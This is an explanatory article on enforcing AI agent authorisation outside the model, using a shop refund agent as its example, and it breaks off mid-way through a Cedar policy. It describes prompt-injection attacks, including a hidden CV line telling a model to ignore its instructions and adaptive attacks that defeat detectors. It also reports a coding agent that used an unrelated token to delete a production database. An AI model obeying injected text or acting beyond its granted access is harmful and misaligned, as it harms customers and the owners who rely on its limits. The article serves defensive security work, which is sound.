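# Enforcing authorisation for AI agents outside the model, and testing permission filters, idempotency keys and confirmation steps

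## How an agent acts through tools, and whose authority it uses

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, other programs carry it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Companies use agents to answer support requests, edit code, search records and pay out money. These actions affect real accounts and customers, so something has to determine which of them may run and on whose behalf. Security engineers call that decision authorisation, and they worked out most of its principles on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Agents complicate authorisation because the program requesting the action is a language model, whose next request depends on whatever text it has just read.

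### One refund, step by step

For example, a shop's support staff might work through an agent. Ana, an employee, may see only tickets from EU customers. She may refund at most 100 euros, and a refund above 50 euros needs confirmation, which means an authorised person has to approve that one call before it runs. The agent has four tools, which are functions that the shop's software can run at the model's request.

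| Tool | What it does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| search_tickets | finds support tickets | read |
| read_order | returns the details of an order | read |
| issue_refund | pays money back to a customer | irreversible write |
| send_email | sends a message out of the shop | irreversible write |

The labels follow the three tiers in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026). The lowest tier is for tools that only read, the middle tier is for changes the user can reverse, such as moving a file or saving a draft, and the top tier is for actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer value. Ana's agent has no tools in the middle tier, though a tool for saving draft replies would belong there. Iyer and Suresh Babu give the higher label to a tool that falls between two tiers, because a label that is too high only adds a check, while one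 that is too low can give the agent a power that nobody authorised.

Toolmakers can also publish labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, defines four hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating it is harmless, and whether it reaches the outside world. By default, a tool without hints counts as a destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. But the standard requires clients to distrust the hints unless they come from a trusted server, so the shop should keep its own table.

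Now Ana types that a customer's mug arrived cracked and asks for a refund of 30 euros on order 4417. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes this message to the model together with a description of each tool and its arguments. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request along these lines:

```
{ "id": "call_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_eur": 30 } }
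```

No money has moved yet, because a model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models. The harness reads the tool name and arguments and sends a request to the shop's payment service. The request includes a credential, a secret key or token that the service accepts as proof of who is calling. The service pays the refund and returns a response. The harness converts the response to text, attaches the call's id to link the result to the call, and sends it to the model with the conversation so far. The model then either proposes another call or writes Ana a closing reply.

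OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for the GPT models and lists refunds among its examples of what a tool might do. It also advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls, so a harness that checks only the first would let the rest through unchecked. The model's only information about the outcome of a refund is what the harness returns. If the call fails, the harness returns it with an error flag, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

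Ordinary software runs between the model's proposal and the payment, and a check there can stop the call, change it or let it through, whatever the model wrote. The shop cannot check every tool call this way. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers and usually reports those calls to the application after they have finished, so a check in the shop's harness would come too late.

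### Ana's rights and the agent's credential

Suppose the shop has given the harness a single service key that allows refunds of any amount on any order. Ana logs in with her password, and the harness presents the key. This confirms the identity of both, but nothing has yet checked whether Ana is allowed to make this refund.

Saltzer and Schroeder named the two halves of this problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and the names are still used. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorise is to grant a principal access to something. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. In the shop, authentication has succeeded for both Ana and the harness, and the payment service has authorised the harness. If Ana asks for 400 euros, the service will pay, because it treats the harness as the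 principal and the harness has unlimited refund rights.

Giving the agent Ana's own credential would help only partly. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent with a person's credential gets all of that person's access but none of the habits that keep the person to the job. In their example, an agent has to summarise the issues of one engineering project but holds a credential that opens many. The issue tracker treats every read as valid, even though the organisation considers only one project part of the task. A person opens records one at a time and chooses what to take elsewhere, whereas an agent can read every record the credential opens and put the text straight into the model's context.

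Any check on Ana's rights must also reliably establish who is asking, and it should not rely on the tool call's arguments for this. If issue_refund had an argument called "employee", the model could fill in the name of Ana's manager, either by mistake or by following instructions in text it had read. Millstone and colleagues have the platform attach the identity outside the arguments that the agent controls. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar design for reliability, with developers leaving out arguments that their code already knows. Its example is a refund function with no parameters, where the application adds the order number itself.

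### The confused deputy

Programs that hold more authority than the people they work for are a long-standing hazard. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

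Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, since people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not contain a list of sensitive files, because somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because it had one authority from the company and another from the user, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file.

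Tymshare's engineers let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The user then has to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

Ana's agent is in the same position as the compiler: it works for Ana but uses the shop's authority, through the shop's service key. When the agent asks for 400 euros, the request doesn't show that it came from Ana. The payment service would have refused the same request if it had been made with Ana's authority.

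Hardy's compiler did what its code specified, and an engineer could in principle trace every place where it opened a file. A language model, however, also takes direction from the text it reads. Prompt injection is text in that material that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In the shop, the hidden line would be in a customer's ticket. Ana asks for a summary, the model reads the ticket, and its next tool call issues a refund that nobody at the shop asked for.

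David C argues that this flaw may never be fully fixed. A database can separate commands from data because it processes them differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. In August 2026, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection first among risks for language-model applications for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' concern more than the number of known incidents.

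An agent can make a bad tool call without an attacker being involved. Millstone and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted whether the call comes from an injection, a model error or the agent trying too hard to finish the task, and their controls do not need to distinguish between these causes.

### Least privilege

If an agent can always be confused, the authority it can use determines how much damage it can do. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for protection, and the page listing them is reprinted in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017).

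An agent's task changes with every message, and so do the privileges it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that a developer asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. When the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. The maker of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but nobody can do this for a request that the user has not yet made.

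Ana's limits therefore set only the most the agent may ever do. While it summarises a ticket, the agent needs neither issue_refund nor send_email, and the harness could withhold both. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer has no right to issue refunds, so an agent that has read a customer's ticket would lose issue_refund. That is safe, but a support agent's job is to read complaints and act on them. A shop that wants the agent to issue refunds after reading tickets has to accept some risk, and the limits determine how much. An injected refund of 400 euros exceeds Ana's ceiling and fails, and one of 95 euros waits for a person to approve it, but one of 45 euros on an EU order would go through because it looks like Ana's ordinary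 work.

### The reference monitor

A limit works only if some mechanism enforces it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor to protect a shared computer from malicious users who are authorised to log in. The monitor checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson pictures the list as a matrix with users and programs in the rows, resources in the columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Ana's 100-euro limit does not fit in such a cell because it depends on an argument of the call. The shop therefore needs a policy, which is a set of written rules that a machine can evaluate against the whole request.

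Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

The report then applies them to a real machine, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse in full, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

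A shop's check on refunds can fail in the same ways. If the agent has a tool for running shell commands and the payment key is in a file that those commands can read, the agent can issue a refund without going through the check. If the agent can edit the file that sets the 100-euro limit, it can tamper with the check. And if the checker is itself a language model, no test can cover its behaviour completely. Christodorescu and colleagues remark that if a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the calls and to validate every request there against policy.

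The monitor does not establish who the user is. Anderson assumes that authentication, physical security and protected communication lines are already in place, so even a perfect monitor will apply the wrong person's rights if it receives the wrong name.

Two further rules cover cases that the policy's author did not foresee. Under default deny, a call runs only if some rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue, on the page that Levenchko's slides reprint, that this makes mistakes easier to detect. If the shop forgets to permit an action, an employee is refused and complains. If the shop instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, the action goes through, and in normal use nobody may notice. If a developer adds a fifth tool that exports customer records and writes no rule for it, default deny blocks every call to it.

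A system fails closed if it refuses a call when the authorisation check itself breaks down. The design by Millstone and colleagues denies every call by default, and an error in identifying the agent, loading the policy or evaluating it leaves the call denied. The drawback is that Ana cannot refund even five euros while the policy service is down. Most shops should accept that for payments, since a customer can wait an hour for a refund.

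### Three harms at the support desk

An agent may try to issue a refund of 400 euros because Ana asked for it or because a ticket contains a hidden instruction to do so. In either case, the call should never run. Who is asking, which tool is being called and the amount are all known beforehand, so a check before the payment service can stop the call before it does any harm.

On another day Ana asks for all tickets about late deliveries. The request is legitimate, and refusing it would only keep her from her work. But the service key gives access to tickets from every region, so the result includes some from customers in the United States. Once the model has that text in its context, it can include it in the answer to Ana or in an email to somebody else. The tickets that Ana may not see therefore have to be removed from the response before the model receives it. Millstone and colleagues call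 this exposure control and keep it separate from authorisation because it acts on the response.

Ana may refund 30 euros for the cracked mug, and the policy permits it. The payment service issues the refund, but its response is lost on the network. The harness times out and retries the request, so the customer receives 60 euros. Each request was within Ana's rights, so no permission rule would have blocked the second. An idempotency key, an identifier by which the service recognises a repeated request, would prevent the duplicate refund. It would not prevent a single refund of 80 euros to the wrong customer, or an email to the wrong address. The shop cannot recall either of them, so its remaining chance to catch the error is a confirmation step before the call runs.

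## Why instructions to the model are not access control

The easiest way to impose Ana's limits is to write them into the system prompt, the text that the harness puts before every conversation. The model will usually comply. But a language model does not keep commands separate from data, so if a customer's ticket says that the 100-euro limit does not apply to damaged goods, no separate mechanism determines whether the ticket or the system prompt takes precedence.

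A rule in the prompt therefore changes how often the model proposes a 400-euro refund. The software behind the model determines whether that refund goes through, and with the shop's unlimited service key, it does. Even if each crafted ticket has only a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends a hundred tickets has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A line of code in front of the payment service that rejects any amount above 100 euros rejects a 400-euro refund every time, whatever the ticket contains.

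### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. No attacker was involved. Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It looked for another one, found an API token in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to the hosting company Railway to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

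The agent's command carried a Railway token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly says that the agent found an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud. Crane prints the command, as does Abdelwahab in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and it goes to Railway's API. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but Railway's changelog entry *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes it as long-lived and account-scoped, meaning that it gave access to everything in the account.

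The two sides also disagree on whether PocketOS could have chosen a weaker token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens differ in which projects they give access to, not in which operations they permit. So even a narrower token for managing the production system's domains might have been able to delete that system's data.

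PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor's system prompt contained rules of its own. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands and listed the principles it had violated. This explanation is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards, but it does show the wording of one rule. That rule covers git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, whereas the agent deleted the volume with a web request. A colleague would have understood that the rule was also meant to protect databases, but nothing in the system made the model apply it that way.

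Railway later recovered the data and changed its API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions in its dashboard. This protects customers from any caller, whatever instructions that caller was given. Crane also concludes that safeguards belong outside the prompt: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

### Six rules in a prompt, and a boundary outside it

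The shop cannot learn from one incident how often prompt rules fail. Millstone and colleagues measured this by giving the same 71 tasks to three groups of agents. The agents worked on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking issues and support requests, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. The first group received only a role and a set of tools. The second also had six explicit rules about handling data in the prompt. The third had the same six rules and worked behind a boundary, a proxy that checks each call against a policy and removes protected data from each response. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 3,621 trials, including several variants tested on only one model each.

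A trial failed if the logs showed that protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect in the backend. This measure does not depend on the agent's own report. Two language models separately judged whether the agent had done the job. The table gives the share of trials across all four models, and its last two rows use the first judge's verdicts.

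| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work fulfilled without a leak or failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

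The rules reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5 to 3.7 percent, but protected data entered the context almost as often as before. By the time a model can apply a rule about what to reveal, the harness has already given it the data. With the boundary in place, only two trials failed in the main comparison. In both, the agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the usual address format.

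Part of the gap follows from the design of the test, which counts protected data in the context, the very thing the boundary exists to prevent. Forbidden backend changes are a fairer comparison, since a model that followed its rules would have made none. The rate of these changes was 5.5 percent with the prompt alone and 0.0 percent with the boundary. The tasks also differ from ordinary office work, because 66 of the 71 required the policy to remove, hold or refuse something. Some groups of similar tasks were much larger than others. When the researchers gave every group equal weight, the boundary's advantage shrank from 57.4 to 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), though the prompt alone did not do better than the boundary in any group.

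The results may be biased because all four authors work for Redpanda Data, a vendor with its own production version of the boundary, and they built the tasks, policies and mock systems themselves. They have released the code and transcripts, so others can recompute the figures without paying for new model calls.

In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker. It pressed the agents for up to 15 turns and could rephrase its request after each reply. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the boundary added. Because the attacker did not know the policy and did not probe the proxy with malformed calls, these runs are stronger evidence against prompt rules than for this proxy.

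Many companies add a second model that reviews the agent's answers. Millstone and colleagues tested this on Sonnet. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each message and either passed or replaced it. The failure rate was 58.6 percent, hardly better than the 61.9 percent for Sonnet with prompt rules alone. The reviewer saw a message only after the tools had run, so it could not remove data from the context or undo a change. In the shop, it could stop the agent from telling Ana about a 400-euro refund, but the customer would keep the money. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, and some of its refusals replaced useful answers.

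The boundary also lowered the share of fulfilled tasks from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. This drop is not the rate at which the boundary refuses legitimate work, because ten tasks asked for something the policy forbids and two for something it holds for approval, and the judges still counted the requested action as the job. All twelve scored zero behind the boundary, as they should have. Those twelve tasks out of 71 can explain at most 17 points of the 18-point fall, so the boundary must also have hindered some permitted work. Agents fulfilled 71.7 percent of the tasks in which the boundary removed part of the data or the request. Measuring the false-denial rate would require many ordinary requests that the policy allows in full, and the suite contained five.

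### A detector that stopped every attack

The experiment in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) favours the external check less clearly. It ran two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. The agents had tools for sending email, running shell commands and changing industrial equipment settings, and they read tool outputs containing an injected instruction. The experiment tested each defence against 156 attacks per model.

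Some of the defences relied on models. One was a warning in the prompt. Another added spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. A third combined spotlighting with a detector, which was the same model prompted to classify text as an injection or not. The external defence was a monitor written in ordinary code that permitted only the actions the user's request needed and restricted where confidential data could go.

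The researchers recorded separately whether the model proposed the attacker's call and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
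| Monitor | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the monitor in place, both models proposed the attacker's call about as often as with no defence, but the monitor blocked nearly all of these calls. The warning reduced proposals from the larger model and made no detectable difference to the smaller one, and any call that either model proposed still went ahead.

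On the larger model, however, spotlighting with a detector did better than the monitor. None of the 156 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed all 78 harmless runs. Every attack that passed the monitor belonged to a single task, in which the user had asked for a report and the injected text told the agent to falsify it. The monitor allowed this because writing the report was a permitted action, whereas the detector could recognise the injected instruction as an attack.

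The result has limits. On the smaller model, the same two defences let 10 percent of attacks through, and the agent completed only 37 percent of the harmless runs, compared with 50 percent without any defence. The monitor's figures were low partly because it permitted exactly the actions that the researchers' scoring treated as authorised. A shop has to write its own policy and will make mistakes in it. Most importantly, the attack texts were fixed in advance, and nobody looked for wording that would get past the detector.

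### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, searched for wording that would defeat 12 published defences, tuning an attack to each. In the search-based version, a language model writes candidate texts, a program tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the model rewrites the most successful ones. This repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

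The attack success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks got past spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Three of four detectors let through over 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. Attacks also got through when the researchers combined several guardrails. The combination that Aljumaily and colleagues tested would probably not keep its perfect score against an adaptive search, though nobody has tried one on it.

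Detectors struggle with attacks that read like ordinary company procedure. One successful attack was a note saying that, under a new company policy, staff must log each change to the calendar by deleting a certain temporary file. The note contains no threat and no command to ignore earlier instructions, so a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many genuine notes about procedure. In the shop, a ticket could claim in the same tone that every replacement order comes with a 45-euro goodwill payment.

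Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the confidence score after each attempt, neither of which a dishonest customer has. But they also held a competition in which over 500 people, with less information, found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. The researchers compared the participants with the automated search on a subset of cases. The participants together succeeded in every case, and the search succeeded in 69 percent.

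*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. It ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that worked was a filter in application code, which checked each reply before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits a secret that must not appear in a reply, but it would not stop a refund, which happens before the reply exists.

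Newer models resist prompt injection better, which is the best argument for relying on them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that older attack collections no longer worked on leading models by the middle of 2025. Human attackers in a public competition kept finding new attacks after that, but by autumn 2026 fewer than 1 percent of the attacks reused from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A shop that tested its agent with known attacks today might see no failures.

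The same Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of agents search for an injection in parallel, share notes and copy from each other's best attempts. The injection must trigger a tool call that has nothing to do with the user's request and does no obvious harm, such as recording a health measurement while the user is booking a tutor. An attack counts only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. The strongest version of the attacker succeeded against even the most robust models in the test, including four versions of Gemini with their external protections switched off. Every model tested became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

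Harmless targets may make the attack easier, since a model that would refuse to send out passwords has no such reason to refuse to log a measurement. The shop is still at risk, because an injected refund of 45 euros looks just as harmless.

There is much less evidence of this kind for external checks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested these defences with fixed attacks too, and calls the current confidence in them premature. The paper adaptively tests one of them, Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. An attacker who knows the policy will look for harmful actions that it permits and for arguments that it interprets incorrectly. External checks have the advantage that such gaps are in rules and code, where the shop can find and close them.

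### Whether guard models respect permissions

A fixed rule cannot judge meaning. If a customer invents the damage to a mug and Ana's agent refunds 45 euros, the refund breaks none of her limits. A rule on the amount also cannot distinguish an honest email from one that carries a fraudulent link. A guard model is a language model that reviews another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. It can detect from the ticket that the customer's story does not fit the order, but that is not a reason to let it decide permissions as well.

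*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guards can tell permitted operations from forbidden ones. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden after someone has revoked it. Two contexts in each scenario are permitted and two are forbidden, so a guard that always blocks refunds gets half of the refund contexts wrong. Three security specialists labelled the contexts, and the test used 160 of the 200.

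Two of the eight guard configurations made no mistakes: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with the authorisation rules in its prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. NVIDIA's Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, included as a control because it screens for harmful content, allowed 72. A refund is not harmful content, so a filter of that type has no grounds to block it, whoever asks for it.

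A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that evaluate written access rules. Qwen3.5-27B, the best guard, got 99.1 percent right, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Safeguard, which made no errors on the scenarios, refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden ones. The rule engines supplied the correct answers for this test, so a model could at most match them. Where the shop can write its rules formally, a model can do no better than the engine and costs more to run.

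Counting blocked operations can also make a guard look better than it is. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its decision along with the policy requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence. It let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were blocked only because the software could not parse the guard's response, and an unreadable response blocks the call. Parsing failures also blocked lawful operations, and only 10 of 80 ran. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden one did. In repeated runs with the fixed format, however, the model allowed up to six forbidden operations.

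Adding another guard does not reliably help. If both must approve a request, the second guard can only add refusals. Putting the strong Qwen3.5-27B behind the weak Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked eight lawful requests, which is worthwhile. Putting Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B removed the single wrong approval but rejected 171 more lawful requests. Jing and colleagues suggest that a team fix a list of lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and reject any change to a guard that blocks one of them. The total number of lawful requests approved can hide such a loss, because it can rise even when a change blocks some requests that used to work.

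### Where prompts and guards help

Ana's limits still belong in the prompt. A model that has read them will rarely propose a refund of 400 euros, so it can tell Ana that she needs a manager without first making a call that fails. Fewer bad proposals also mean fewer refusals in the log, which makes an unusual one easier to notice. The prompt is also the place for guidance that no program can check, such as asking for a photo when the description of the damage is vague.

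A guard model is useful for judging content within permitted actions, and it can also stop crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but still recommend detectors as one limited layer because they are easy to install and block such attacks. The guard should be able to refuse a call that the policy permits, or hold it for a person to review, but it should never be able to permit a call that the policy refuses. An attacker who fools the guard then gains only what Ana's limits already allow. If the guard could approve exceptions, an attacker could raise those limits by writing a persuasive ticket.

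The shop has to measure the guard on its own traffic, and do so again whenever it changes the model, because the guard's effect on harmless tasks can differ between models. In runs by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding spotlighting and a detector to the monitor cut successful attacks to zero on both models. The agent with the larger model completed its harmless tasks as reliably as before, but the share completed by the smaller one fell from 71 to 44 percent.

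## Deciding what the agent may do and writing it as policy

A check outside the model can enforce only what somebody has written down. Ana's limits are not yet precise enough to enforce. For example, "at most 100 euros" could apply to each refund, to all refunds on one order or to everything she pays out in a day. The shop has to choose a meaning and make similar choices for every other tool.

### From a list of tools to Ana's rights

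The work starts with the tools and ends with the person, in five steps:

1. List every tool with all its effects. An email to two customers has two effects, because two people receive it. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a paper on a policy language for agents, registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, their monitor admitted a deletion that nobody had declared. The list should include tools that change permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent without access to some data may still be able to approve somebody else's access.
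2. Name an owner for each resource, someone who answers for what happens to it. In the shop, the head of finance owns refunds and the head of support owns tickets.
3. Have each owner set the most that any agent may do with the resource.
4. Have the team that runs this agent narrow the grant to what the agent's job needs.
5. Narrow it again for the person the agent is working for and for the task.

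What remains is an intersection:

```
effective rights = credential ∩ owner policy ∩ agent policy ∩ user rights
```

Each term is the set of calls that one layer allows, and a call runs only if it is in all four sets. Millstone and colleagues use the first three terms, but a shop whose agent serves many employees also needs the fourth. Suppose finance lets agents refund up to 250 euros on orders less than a year old, while the support team caps its agent's refunds at 150 euros and lets it write only to the customer on the open ticket.

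| Layer | issue_refund | search_tickets, read_order | send_email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential (service key) | any amount, any order | all regions | any address |
| Owner policy | up to 250 euros, orders under a year old | all regions | any customer |
| Agent policy | up to 150 euros | all regions | customer on the open ticket |
| Ana's rights | up to 100 euros, EU orders | EU only | EU customers |
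| All four | up to 100 euros, EU orders under a year old | EU only | EU customer on the open ticket |

The task can add another set of permissions to the intersection, such as read-only access for writing a summary. If the shop later raises Ana's refund limit to 500 euros, her agent's limit stays at 150 euros, and she has to make larger refunds herself.

Oracle A-Team, a group of engineers at Oracle, built a prototype on the same principle. In their example, a user who may read and delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype blocks the agent's attempt to delete the report because the user did not ask for that. It also blocks the agent from opening another team's private report because, although reading a report fits the request, company policy does not let this agent read that one.

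An intersection of permissions can only allow or refuse an action, but some actions, such as a refund of 80 euros, are allowed only once somebody has approved them. Millstone and colleagues therefore rank three outcomes from lowest to highest as deny, hold and permit, and apply the lowest one that any matching restriction gives.

### What each credential lets a misled agent reach

The agent's credential limits the damage it can do when another layer has a gap. With a shared service account, such as the shop's unlimited key, nothing limits the refunds a misled agent can issue once the policy check fails. The payment service's log also shows the same caller no matter who made the request.

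If the agent uses Ana's own token, the payment service can apply her 100-euro limit itself, so a 400-euro refund fails even if the shop's check has a bug. But a misled agent can also reach her mailbox, the staff directory and anything else the token gives access to.

A token that works for only one service and expires after a few minutes exposes much less. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account, supports such tokens. An authorisation server issues the token, and scopes, named permissions such as "create refunds", limit its use. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another. The harness would exchange Ana's sign-in token for one that works only at the payment service and only for refunds. An agent misled by a ticket could still issue any refund that Ana may issue, but it could not read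 her mail with that token. The standard covers impersonation, where the token identifies only Ana, and delegation, where it also identifies the agent. Delegation is better for the shop because an investigator will want to know which refunds Ana made herself.

The Model Context Protocol builds on OAuth. The July 2026 revision of *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that without this rule, a compromised server could reuse a token it had received at another server that trusts the same identity provider.

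Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to a service behind it and requires the server to obtain a separate token for that service. This protects Ana's token, but it can recreate the confused deputy problem between the server and the service. If the server calls the payment service with an unlimited key of its own, the request no longer shows that it came from Ana. The server should use an exchanged token that still identifies her.

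The specification makes authorisation optional and only recommends short token lifetimes, leaving both decisions to the builder. Permissions also accumulate, because when a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server names the missing scope and the client asks for a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. After one refund, Ana's agent could keep the refund scope for the rest of the session, so the harness has to withdraw it by policy between tasks. Dissanayaka adds that a valid grant does not show that "the agent should have wanted it".

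In a company with central sign-in, the identity provider can decide whether a user may reach a server through a particular client. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes an extension in which the provider signs a short-lived statement of that permission, which the client exchanges for an access token. The extension uses a draft standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). The draft's May version expired on 22 November 2026, so builders should look for a successor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to record in tokens who acts for whom, which did not exist when it was published in April. The shop should write the names of both the agent and the user to its own log.

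### The refund rule in Cedar and Rego

A scope such as "create refunds" contains no amount, region or fraud check. These belong in a policy. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Ana's refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"eu_support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.region == "EU" &&
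  context.input.amount_eur > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_eur <= 100
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
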